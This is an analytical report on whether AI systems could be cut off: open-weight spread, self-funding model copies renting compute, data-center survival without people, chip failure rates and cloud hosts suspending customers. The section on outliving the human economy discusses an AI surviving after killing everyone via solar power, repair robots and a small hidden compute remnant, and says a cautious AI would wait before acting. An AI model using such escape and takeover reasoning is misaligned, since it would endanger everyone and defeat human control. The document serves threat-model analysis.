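The newest closed models can't spread in this way unless their weights get out. As long as the weights stay on the computers of the operator and its hosts, the model can run only where those companies put it. An open model like K3 has already spread. Anyone with a gigabit connection can download it in three and a half hours, and Moonshot can't take back the copies.

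### How many places could run it

No complete public register lists the machines that could run K3 at normal speed, so any count is a guess. It can at least be an explicit one:

$$\text{smaller sites}\approx\frac{\text{suitable chips}\times\text{share outside the largest campuses}}{\text{chips per smaller site}}$$

Suppose the world has 4 million accelerators with at least 288 GB of memory, and 5% of them, or 200,000, are outside the large data centers of the big cloud companies and AI developers. Those 200,000 would be spread over 400 sites if a typical site had 500 of them, or 4,000 sites if it had 50. The large data centers add perhaps a few hundred more. Universities, companies and governments also own older chips, and two or three linked machines would often be enough to run a frontier model. Including these, the total could be from about a thousand to a few tens of thousands of sites.

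There are far fewer owners than sites. A cloud company may run a hundred sites from one control system, so someone who wants K3 switched off at all of them has to persuade only that company. But millions of people probably own a computer that could run K3 as slowly as Bambini's laptop does. That takes only about a terabyte of disk space and 64 GB of memory.

Keeping a copy of a model takes far less hardware than doing the work that made the model important. The weights fit on a single disk. But suppose 10 million people each use 100,000 tokens a day, which is easy with agents that work for hours at a time. That is a trillion tokens a day, or 11.6 million per second. At LMSYS's rate, 4,400 chips could produce them if demand were perfectly even. Three times as many chips might be enough for busy hours. They would draw about 23 megawatts and fit in one medium-sized data center. Producing the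 same trillion tokens a day would take 11.6 million laptops running day and night at one token per second each, or about 30 million home graphics cards linked in chains.

There are also not thousands of suitable chips sitting idle. The Epoch Brief reports a rough estimate by two of its researchers that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. If that is right, a fleet without an established operator would have to outbid customers who are already short of computing power.

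### An AI that pays for its own machines

Most machines can be rented, so an AI system that could earn money might not need a company's support. In 2024, METR, which ran the experiments with programmers, examined whether AI agents outside human control could earn money, acquire computing power and multiply. It found no decisive barrier to their doing this on a large scale once they were capable enough, which the models of that time were not. Agents have since become far better at long practical tasks, but some technical barriers to fully independent operation remain.

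Hyperstack's test copy of K3 cost $64 an hour to rent, or about $560,000 a year. Moonshot charges $15 for a million tokens of output. At that price, a copy serving one customer at 111 tokens per second would earn about $6 an hour, less than a tenth of its rent. Breaking even would require selling about 1,200 tokens per second, which eight chips can easily produce with enough customers, but finding those customers is hard.

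Competition is the main economic objection. Anyone can rent the same chips and run the same open model, so prices should fall toward the cost of running it, leaving a copy little to save or spend on expansion. Customers would also have reason to prefer a supplier they can sue. A copy working for itself could try to sell something more valuable than tokens, such as finished software, but every company that uses K3 could try the same. A copy might therefore cover its rent for a while but have no good way to grow.

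This objection is weaker for crime, where lawful companies don't compete, and for a model much better than anything others have. It also depends on running costs staying high. A graphics card drawing 600 watts uses about ten cents' worth of electricity an hour, and a small model could earn that with very little work, though it would be about a year behind the best models and limited to odd jobs.

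Payment also requires cooperation from people. Hosts want a customer they can identify, banks want an account holder, and a contract needs a legal party. One person could fill all these roles, perhaps for a share of the income or because they like the model. The copy would then depend on that person about as much as Claude depends on Anthropic, and the person could decide to stop helping. Hyperstack's price was also a "spot" rate, a discount cloud companies usually offer on the condition that they can take the machines back at short notice.

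A self-funding copy is still possible despite these obstacles. But they suggest it would start as a small business with high costs and no reputation, and would be far less entrenched than a system that hospitals already rely on.

### What a scattered copy gives up

A hospital's software sends its requests to a particular address, under a contract, using credentials that let the AI system see patient records. None of this is in the weights. If someone copied the weights onto a thousand laptops, the copies could assess chest pain but would receive no patients' cases. The software would keep sending requests to the old address, and if nothing answered there, the hospital would turn to its nurses and to another supplier.

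A scattered copy could get its work back only if the hospital reconnected it. Triage advice has to arrive within seconds, so the copy couldn't use the laptops for this work. The hospital would want to know who is responsible for mistakes, and its security staff would have to approve the connection. In the Pentagon's case, contractors expected recertification to take months, even for well-known suppliers that the department wanted. Courts and regulators can also reach any service that hospitals can reach and hold to a contract, so a copy can't keep its old customers and fully hide from officials.

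A model can be both widely spread and embedded if distributing it is lawful. vLLM's partners in serving K3 include Alibaba Cloud, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Modal, and a hospital could use the model through any company that offers it. K3 would be very hard to remove everywhere, and many organizations may come to rely on it. But none of these companies gains much leverage from that, because the hospital can get the same model from another.

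If K3's training had given it a harmful tendency, such as doing careless work on certain tasks, every copy would have it, even if the copies never communicated. To avoid it, the hospital would have to switch models rather than hosts. Nobody could now delete every copy of K3, but a hospital that has already tested a second model could stop using K3 the same day.

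## How long data centers keep working without human labor and supplies

Each copy of a model stops when its machine does, however widely the model has spread. A large data center that lost its staff and deliveries would probably run out of power or cooling within days, although most of its chips would still work years later. The table gives typical figures.

| What goes missing | What covers the gap | How long the machines keep running |
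|---|---|---|
| Power from the grid | Batteries, until generators start | 5 to 15 minutes if no generator starts |
| Fuel deliveries during a blackout | Diesel tanks | Half a day to a few days |
| Working pumps and chillers | Heat the coolant and room can absorb | About a minute to a quarter of an hour |
| Water, at sites that cool by evaporation | Storage tanks | Hours to a few days |
| Maintenance of closed cooling loops | Spare pumps and fans | Weeks to months |
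| Repairs to chips, servers and network | Spare machines and automatic rerouting | Months to years, with falling capacity |
| New chips | The chips already installed | Years, possibly decades |

### Power and fuel

Electricity supply on a grid has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls correct small gaps, but people schedule the power plants, repair the lines and keep fuel arriving. Nobody has tested how long a large grid would run unattended, but it might last a few days, or weeks with luck. Many coal plants keep a month or more of fuel in the yard, but a fault elsewhere on the grid can still shut them down. On April 28, 2025, the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds, and operators worked into the next morning to restore it using hydroelectric plants and power from neighboring countries. Without operators, a collapse like that could be permanent.

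AI makes it harder to balance electricity supply and demand. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training one of its models, describes tens of thousands of GPUs pausing or resuming work at the same moment, which could suddenly raise or lower the data center's power use by tens of megawatts.

If the grid fails, batteries power the data center for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for a day or two. A large generator burns about 0.27 liters of diesel per kilowatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site needs 27,000 liters an hour, nearly a full road tanker, or 1.3 million liters for two days.

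The same fuel would last 200 days if the site used only one megawatt, enough to power and cool about 50 of the eight-chip machines that can run K3. Generators need fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours, but a site this size might have 40 of them and could run them one at a time. An AI system that shut down 99% of its machines could therefore keep running through a blackout of several months, though it would lose nearly all its capacity to serve hospitals or anyone else.

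### Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. If the cooling equipment fails while the chips keep running, the time until they overheat is roughly

$$t=\frac{m\,c\,\Delta T}{P}$$

Here $m$ is the mass of the coolant, $c$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of it by one degree, $\Delta T$ is how much it can safely warm, and $P$ is the power. If a rack of AI servers draws 130 kilowatts and its cooling loop holds 100 kilograms of water that can safely warm by 20°C, the water reaches that limit about 64 seconds after cooling fails. Air-cooled rooms with less power per rack may have ten minutes or more. Chips slow down and then switch themselves off when they get too hot, so a cooling failure usually interrupts the work without destroying the hardware.

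Sites that cool by evaporation use roughly one to two liters of water per kilowatt-hour. At 100 megawatts, that is 2.4 to 4.8 million liters a day, and few sites could store enough to last long. Closed loops reuse their water, but someone eventually has to replace leaking seals, clean the filters and treat the water against corrosion. Running fewer machines also helps, because it reduces the heat.

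### How often chips fail

Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The GPU faults in its table, including faults in the GPUs' memory, add up to 268. (The text gives their share as 58.7%, which would be 246.) Converted to a yearly rate per GPU, this is

$$\frac{268}{16{,}384}\times\frac{365}{54}\approx0.11$$

or 11 faults a year for every 100 GPUs. Tom's Hardware arrived at 9% by counting only the two largest categories.

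Many of these faults don't ruin the chip. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training, distinguishes failures that let the same hardware resume work from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. A memory error, for example, may end one program but leave the GPU ready to run another. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. But automatic recovery may just move the work to a spare server, and the spares run out if nobody repairs the failed servers.

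Newer figures from Meta are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. At eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 figure was 3.8. The paper attributes 214 of 678 interruptions to GPU memory, computing or temperature faults, or about 3 faults a year per 100 GPUs. Some faults listed under other headings also involved GPUs, so the true figure is somewhat higher. But one faulty machine can cause many interruptions, and 37 interruptions from numerical errors were traced to seven servers.

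The best long record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,220 failures among 19,319 of its older GPUs. Few of the newer replacements failed. Titan's GPUs ran for more than 100,000 GPU-years, so about 4% failed per year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a failure rate of 30% a year, based on an average of 2.8 years before failure. That rate would have produced about 30,000 failures on Titan, seven times the recorded number. The 2.8-year average probably covers only the GPUs that failed.

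Other evidence also suggests that chips can last. Goedecke, a software engineer, cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old TPUs in constant use. Goedecke also cites the head of AWS, who said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Tom's Hardware reports a much shorter life of one to three years, but its source is an unnamed Google architect. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate of about three years, but this is how long a chip earns more than it costs. An AI system that couldn't get newer chips would have no reason to retire a working one just because it no longer earned more than it cost.

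### What would be left after five years

If chips fail permanently at a constant rate $r$ and nobody replaces them, the share still working after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$. The share of eight-chip servers with every chip still working is much smaller, at $e^{-8rt}$. The table uses 4% a year as its central estimate of $r$. The 11% rate comes from counting every GPU fault in the Llama 3 run as permanent, and the 30% rate is GATE's assumption.

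| Permanent failures per year | Still working | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Chips | 96% | 89% | 82% |
| 4% | Servers with all eight chips | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| 11% | Chips | 90% | 72% | 58% |
| 11% | Servers with all eight chips | 41% | 7% | 1% |
| 30% | Chips | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| 30% | Servers with all eight chips | 9% | 0.1% | Almost none |

In the central case, more than four-fifths of the chips still work after five years, but only a fifth of the servers still have all eight of theirs working. A technician could recover most of the difference without new parts by moving good chips from broken servers into others. Software could recover some of it, since 56% of the servers would have at least seven working chips, but most large models are set up to run on eight. For the first five years, the lack of repair workers therefore reduces computing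 capacity more than the lack of new chips does.

The calculation covers only the GPUs in a server. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of hardware failed each month and often needed repair by the vendor. If that figure refers to servers, 22% to 46% would fail within a year. The formula also assumes that failures are independent and don't become more common with age. On Titan, faulty resistors caused both main types of failure, and a defect like this in one type of component can disable thousands of chips of the same design within a few years.

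Networks fail more slowly. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that each month at Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed, and 0.051% of those switches failed. At those rates, about 2% of each would be out of service after three years without repairs. A failed switch can cut off every server attached to it, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches.

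Some repairs do not require physical work. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) sorts by cause the maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Software accounted for 46%, hardware for 41% and the building or its surroundings for 13%. AI agents could plausibly fix many of the software problems, and a remote reset clears some of the hardware faults.

Even a simple reset needs someone or something to notice the problem. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta, a system with 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. One memory error on Delta continued for 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset. GPU faults caused none of the system's eight system-wide outages in 855 days. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed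 the power supply.

### New chips

Chip factories need a steady supply of labor, ultrapure chemicals, gases and replacement parts. A batch of advanced chips takes about three months and more than a thousand steps to make, and the most advanced machines for printing circuits have about 100,000 parts. If workers or supplies stopped coming, production would stop almost at once and unfinished batches would be lost. Even in a working economy, building a new factory takes five years, according to Pirrone and colleagues.

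A chip embargo would take much longer to disable a data center than a cutoff of power or fuel, so people who control chip exports have slower leverage. Installed chips would keep running, and if 4% failed each year, the fleet would take about 17 years to shrink by half. The embargo would hurt the operator sooner than that, because competitors with newer chips could serve better models more cheaply and the operator couldn't expand to meet growing demand.

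### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

An attack can do more damage in a minute than wear does in years. On March 1, 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack knocked out two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region. Amazon separates these zones so that one accident can't disable them all. This works well against fires and power cuts, but an attacker can target several zones on the same day.

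Strikes on Amazon data centers damaged the buildings and their power supply, and firefighting water ruined more equipment, according to Amazon's statement in Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Rented servers, storage and databases went down, and outages spread to banking and payments, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported.

Amazon's customers got their services back long before Amazon could repair the buildings. EnterpriseAM, a business news site that went down in the attack, reported soon afterwards that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and several financial apps were running again. EnterpriseAM had moved its site to another Amazon region and restored missing data by hand from its own computers.

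On April 30 Amazon said that restoring its operations would take several months and advised customers to move everything they could access to other regions, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported that by September 15 Amazon had concluded it could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of the UAE zones. Most customers had re-established their operations elsewhere, but data stored only at those sites was lost. Amazon is still working to replace the infrastructure and has not given a completion date.

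The continuing danger and the time needed to get equipment and workers are more likely than a shortage of money to explain why the sites were still down after six months. Money is unlikely to be the reason because Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure. An AI system without an economy to supply it would have none of Amazon's means of rebuilding.

A model with copies of its weights in several countries would survive such an attack, as most of Amazon's customers did, but it would lose computing capacity. Haranas quotes a service provider who described spare capacity for running AI as scarce, so work moved from a destroyed site may have to displace other users' work. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers. These would be harder to hit, but their power lines and cooling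 equipment would still have to reach the surface.

### Whether an AI could outlive the human economy

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably lose too, because it depends on people to run the power plants and make spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and the factories that make new ones rely on unwritten know-how that engineers acquire through apprenticeship and experience. Other organizations have found this know-how hard to copy. AI Impacts was responding to a well-known 2022 claim by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second.

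AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do all of this itself. But it couldn't be confident without practicing, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory or power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead try to persuade or force the skilled workers to cooperate, but there are many of them, spread around the world. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and so needs to survive. AI Impacts points out that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seize power.

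Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an AI could keep running and eventually rebuild the chip industry from a small amount of surviving hardware. He imagines that everyone dies at once and leaves behind an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect chips and panels from houses and data centers to run more copies of the AI, build more robots from salvaged parts, and repair one another. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and chips may last for decades if the AI keeps them clean and cool. Rebuilding a chip industry would take a long time, but no people would be left to rush the AI. A critic who had expected the AI to fail along with the grid conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild, though slowly.

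The engineering evidence supports Byrnes on power. An eight-chip machine drawing 14 kilowatts uses 336 kilowatt-hours a day. In a sunny place, about 175 ordinary solar panels could supply that and would fit on a supermarket roof. Three electric-car batteries could power the machine overnight. Byrnes's single chip would need perhaps an eighth as much energy, but this assumes that a future AI this capable could run on one chip.

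He is also probably right about the chips. AI Impacts' five to seven years is too short as a physical limit, since at 4% a year about three-quarters of chips would still work after seven years and 30% after 30. *SSH-Net* (2026) finds that Titan's GPUs survived less well in the top cage of each cabinet than in the bottom one. Heat probably explains much of this, because the cooling air flowed upward. Engineers often estimate the effect of temperature on wear with the Arrhenius formula,

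$$\frac{r_1}{r_2}=\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_2}-\frac{1}{T_1}\right)\right]$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the failure rates at absolute temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $E_a$ is an energy that depends on the type of wear. With a common value of 0.7 electronvolts, cooling a chip from 80°C to 60°C reduces the rate by a factor of four. If that held for every kind of failure, the 4% would fall to 1%, and 74% of chips would survive for 30 years. It doesn't hold for manufacturing defects or for solder that cracks as chips warm and cool, and nobody has run modern AI chips for anything like that long.

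A small population would also have plenty of spares. If the grid failed and only 1% of the world's accelerators had power, the other 99% could supply parts if the robots reached them before damp and leaking roofs ruined them. Batteries would probably become a problem before chips did, because lithium-ion cells lose capacity within 10 to 20 years even in storage. The AI could then either run only in daylight or learn to make simpler batteries.

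Byrnes's assumptions about robots are harder to defend. He notes that student-built robots costing about $20,000 can already cook and vacuum, but replacing a motor's bearings or a chip soldered to a board takes precise tools and a lot of practice. Two robots could also break in the same month. Starting with thousands would make breakdowns much less likely to stop repairs, and Byrnes expects that an AI capable of such an attack would have many robots in different places.

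Rebuilding the chip industry is the most speculative step. Byrnes suggests that the AI could draw circuits with electron beams, using machines far simpler than today's most advanced chipmaking tools. These machines are very slow, so he imagines millions of them in warehouses covering a square kilometer. To build them, a colony of scavenging robots would first need mines, metalworking and chemical plants. AI Impacts' point about unwritten know-how applies fully here, although an AI with decades to experiment might rediscover what it needed. Failure rates are not enough to predict whether it would succeed before its old chips wore out.

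The evidence supports part of AI Impacts' case. An AI that destroyed today's economy would lose nearly all its computing power within days or weeks, and its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. A cautious AI with distant goals would have good reason to wait until it needed people less. But the argument that people would notice its preparations is weaker if the AI needs only the small remnant Byrnes describes. A warehouse with solar panels, a few racks of chips and some repair robots would attract far less attention than a chip factory, and a person or company could own it for ordinary reasons.

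## How hosting and cloud companies have cut off customers

If a hosting company disables a customer's account, the customer's work on the host's chips stops within minutes, even if the chips could run for years. Hosts have cut off websites, a social network, an oil refiner and part of an army. No host has publicly cut off a leading AI developer.

### What the contract allows

The standard customer agreement from AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, lets Amazon suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably decides that the customer poses a security risk, may be committing fraud, could expose Amazon to liability, has seriously broken the agreement or hasn't paid. The customer still owes any fees that build up during the suspension. Amazon can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities",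 which can be made without a court order.

After an ordinary termination, customers have another 30 days to retrieve their data, but Amazon doesn't promise this when it terminates immediately. The agreement also rules out compensation for lost profits and limits most other claims to what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. If a company that pays Amazon $1 million a year loses $20 million of business to a mistaken suspension, it can recover at most $1 million and possibly nothing.

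Some clauses give customers more warning. AWS normally gives a customer two business days to remove content that breaks its rules. According to contract language collected by Law Insider, Oracle promises advance notice of a suspension when practicable and keeps the customer's data available in the meantime. Large AI developers negotiate their own terms, such as the 90 days' notice in Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, but most of those terms are secret.

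### Which service is hardest to replace

In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, listed eleven kinds of organization that help put a page in front of a reader, including hosts, networks, domain registrars and browser makers. He wrote that any of them could block the page.

Servers and domain names are usually the easiest to replace. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks on December 1, 2010, while the site was publishing secret US diplomatic cables. Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had contacted Amazon about the site, but Amazon said it acted because WikiLeaks didn't own the material and might endanger people by publishing it. WikiLeaks quickly moved to a Swedish host. When its domain-name provider dropped it that week, the site reappeared within hours at a Swiss web address. Volunteers soon made more than a thousand copies of it.

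Payment services were much harder for WikiLeaks to replace than hosting. PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to it in December 2010. In October 2011 WikiLeaks said the blockade had cost it 95% of its revenue, and it suspended publishing to focus on raising money.

For a website that people want to take down, protection against attacks can matter more than the server. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a site with traffic until it stops responding. Such an attack can cost as little as $10 to order (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023, *No Easy Way Out*), but absorbing a large one takes an enormous network, which few companies have. Fortune (2017) reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had also pointed to a lack of competition among security services and registrars. At a lower level of the infrastructure,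 only about 15 companies run the largest networks that connect the rest of the internet.

A phone app needs an app store as well as hosting, and in 2021 iPhone owners had practically no way to install an app that Apple refused. A service is hardest to replace when it has few suppliers, especially if they would all refuse a customer for the same reason. Having few competitors can also make a supplier hesitate to cut off a customer. Harica, a Greek company that certifies websites, announced in May 2023 that it would revoke certificates for the harassment forum Kiwi Farms. It postponed the decision a day later, after someone pointed out that only one other company issued certificates of that kind.

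### Sites that lost their hosts or protection

| Customer and supplier | Date | Notice | Time down |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, Amazon | December 2010 | Little or none | Hours |
| Daily Stormer, Cloudflare | August 2017 | None | Brief, according to Cloudflare |
| 8chan, Cloudflare | August 2019 | Hours | About three months |
| Parler, Amazon | January 2021 | About a day | About five weeks |
| Kiwi Farms, Cloudflare and others | September and October 2022 | Little or none | 15 full days, in two periods |
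| Nayara Energy, Microsoft | July 2025 | None, according to Nayara | About two days |
| Israeli military unit, Microsoft | September 2025 | Six weeks of public review | No operational harm, according to Israeli officials |
| Railway, Google Cloud | May 2026 | None | About eight hours |

In 2017, Cloudflare dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer under a clause that let it remove any customer at its sole discretion. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he finally decided to act because the site's team claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared its ideology. GoDaddy had already given the site 24 hours to find another provider, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service*. Two years later, Prince conceded in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that the Daily Stormer had quickly returned through a competitor and that the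 site boasted of having more readers than ever.

He expected the same of 8chan, a forum where the suspect in a mass shooting in El Paso appeared to have posted a hate-filled statement. CRN's *Cloudflare Cuts Service For ‘Cesspool Of Hate’ 8Chan After El Paso Shooting* reported that the forum went down within hours. It found a replacement for Cloudflare almost immediately, but the replacement rented its servers from Voxility, which refused to host 8chan. The forum came back in November under a new name, but its case shows that a customer can lose service because of a company it has never dealt with.

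Cloudflare came to regret both decisions. In late August 2022, Prince and Starzak wrote in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that authoritarian governments had responded by asking Cloudflare to stop protecting human rights groups, often quoting the company's own justifications. Prince and Starzak concluded that Cloudflare shouldn't have the power to withdraw protection from sites because it found their content repugnant. Three days later it dropped Kiwi Farms, citing an "immediate threat to human life" (Fortune, 2022). A host's stated policy is evidently a weak guide to what it will do in an emergency.

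### Parler's five weeks offline

Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. It claimed 15 million accounts and a million downloads a day, and Amazon had warned it several times about its users' posts, according to *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* on Eric Goldman's blog. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on January 11, 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol. *Dead end for Parler Judge denies restoration on Amazon*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that Amazon told the court this was a last resort against violent plans to disrupt the presidential transition. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores the same weekend.

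Parler sued Amazon and lost an early ruling on January 21, 2021. According to the lawyer Levy, the judge agreed that the contract allowed Amazon to suspend Parler and to terminate it without notice. Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle* that Parler was then relying on a Russian-owned service for a bare-bones page. Parler reopened on February 15 with a small American host, but Apple didn't readmit it to its app store until May, and Google didn't until September 2022.

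Parler never recovered its audience. By late 2022, app analysts estimated that it had tens of thousands of daily users, and a new owner closed it in April 2023. Five weeks without servers can't explain all of the decline, since Parler also spent months outside the app stores and faced new rivals, including Trump's own network. But the timing made the loss worse, because Parler went offline in the week when more people wanted to join it than ever before, and they went to other services instead.

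### What happened to Kiwi Farms

The online forum Kiwi Farms is the best-measured case. On August 22, 2022, a Canadian activist began a campaign to have it taken down, after a forum member made a false report that sent armed police to her home. Over the next two months, companies withdrew protection against attacks, domain registration and network connections. Vu and colleagues had been copying the forum's public posts for years, so they could follow it from its start in 2013 to the end of 2022. Their data include 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users, messages on the forum's Telegram channels, estimates of visits to its web addresses, and posts on its main rival.

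Activity on the forum fell by about 20% when Cloudflare dropped it on September 3. The forum remained available at a Russian address until a Russian protection company dropped it two days later. It was completely down from September 19 to 26, and again from October 23 to 29 after Zayo, one of the largest networks, blocked it. Users returned quickly after both outages, but posts, threads, users and visits stayed at about half their earlier levels for the rest of the year.

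To check that this was more than ordinary variation, Vu and colleagues compared daily activity before and after September 3 using a statistic called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta=\frac{N(\text{after}>\text{before})-N(\text{after}<\text{before})}{n_{\text{after}}\times n_{\text{before}}}$$

The measure pairs each day after the cutoff with each day before it, and $N$ counts the pairs in which the later day had more or fewer posts. A value of −1 means that every later day was quieter than every earlier one. For posts the value was −0.89, with the later day quieter in about 95% of the 7,680 pairs (120 later days and 64 earlier ones). Leaving out the 15 days when the forum was offline lowers this only to 94%. Activity on the rival forum didn't change significantly, so a general decline in such forums is an unlikely explanation.

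The study's most quoted figure, that about 87% of casual users left, is less useful because Vu and colleagues counted as casual users 52,430 people who had posted since 2013, many of whom had probably stopped posting years earlier. The same problem affects their finding that half of the 5,159 most active users stayed. The ones who stayed still posted about 3 times a day, compared with 3.5 before.

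Searches for the forum rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's announcement, and nearly 1,500 newcomers posted there by the end of the year. The campaigners lost interest within weeks, but the forum's owner wrote his own defenses against attacks, started a hosting company and routed traffic through networks that would still carry it. The forum regained its old level of activity in 2023, although further attacks and refusals of service later pushed it mainly onto the dark web.

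Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting off services one by one is unlikely to work unless someone also stops the people who maintain the site. The evidence supports this for a forum, which needs only a few ordinary servers that its owner could provide himself.

### Bigger customers and a mistake

Microsoft's two cases in 2025 involved customers with more resources. On July 18 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and Teams messaging. It also cut off the company's access to its own data, according to Nayara's statement in *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (The Week, 2025). Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. Rediff (2025) reported that the service stopped on a Monday and was back at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing.

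Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that the court let Nayara withdraw its request, with permission to return if the problem recurred. No judge decided whether Microsoft had the right to cut off its services, although Nayara described the outcome as a ruling in its favor. The case shows that a European rule can affect an Indian refinery through an American supplier, and that a customer's home court can quickly make that supplier reconsider.

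In September, Microsoft disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli military. The Guardian had reported in August that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Smith (2025) said in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The military kept its other Microsoft services. Before the cutoff, up to 8,000 terabytes of data had left Microsoft's data center, possibly for Amazon's, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Israeli officials quoted by Lawfare said the data was backed up and operations didn't suffer.

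Smith also said that Microsoft doesn't read customers' content in such reviews, so it relied on its own business records and the journalists' findings. A host may take years to learn of a reason to disable an account, even though it can disable one in minutes.

The clearest case from 2026 happened by mistake. Railway hosts other companies' software on Google's cloud, Amazon's cloud and its own machines. On May 19, an automated action at Google suspended Railway's account along with many others. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway got the account back within about ten minutes, but its disks, computers and network had to be restored separately, and the outage lasted about eight hours.

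When Google suspended Railway, Railway's machines outside Google kept running but became unreachable, because the only system that directed incoming traffic ran on Google's cloud and other parts of the network stored the routes for only a short time. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google gave no public reason for the suspension and that at least one Railway customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud. Railway now plans to keep Google only as a backup.

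### Why a host would hesitate to cut off an AI operator

Most of these suppliers could easily do without the customer. Cloudflare says most of its customers pay nothing. Railway says it spends more than $10 million with Google (Sharwood, 2026, *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*). Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth about $41 million a day.

In a November 2026 filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, Fortune reported. It is due to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune. If cutting Anthropic off reduced the value of Amazon's roughly $74 billion stake by a fifth, Amazon would lose about $15 billion on paper, more than Anthropic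 is due to pay it in an average year.

The size of a commitment can exaggerate how much the host needs the customer, because the host could rent the same machines to someone else. Suppose the customer pays $p$ a month, the machines stand idle for $t$ months, and a new customer then pays $q$. Over a year the host loses

$$L=p\,t+(p-q)(12-t)$$

A host that charges SpaceX's price of $1.25 billion a month loses $1.25 billion if its machines stand idle for one month before a new customer takes them at the same price. If they stand idle for six months and then earn only $0.75 billion a month, the host loses $10.5 billion of the $15 billion it would have earned that year. A host therefore needs its largest AI customer much less during a chip shortage than during a glut. Computing power was scarce in 2026, which made hosts more independent than the commitments suggest.

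Losing a large customer does more harm to a smaller host. Nscale, which builds data centers for AI, was planning to sell shares to the public when Microsoft canceled a British data center project with it in October 2026. The cancellation put those plans in doubt, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). A company in that position has little reason to start a dispute with a large customer.

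Hosts also share their largest customers. Anthropic pays for computing mostly with money from investors and Claude users. If Amazon cut it off, Anthropic would earn less and might struggle to pay Google and SpaceX, so those two companies would have a strong interest in keeping it in business. They might lend it capacity, if they had any, or press Amazon to reverse the decision.

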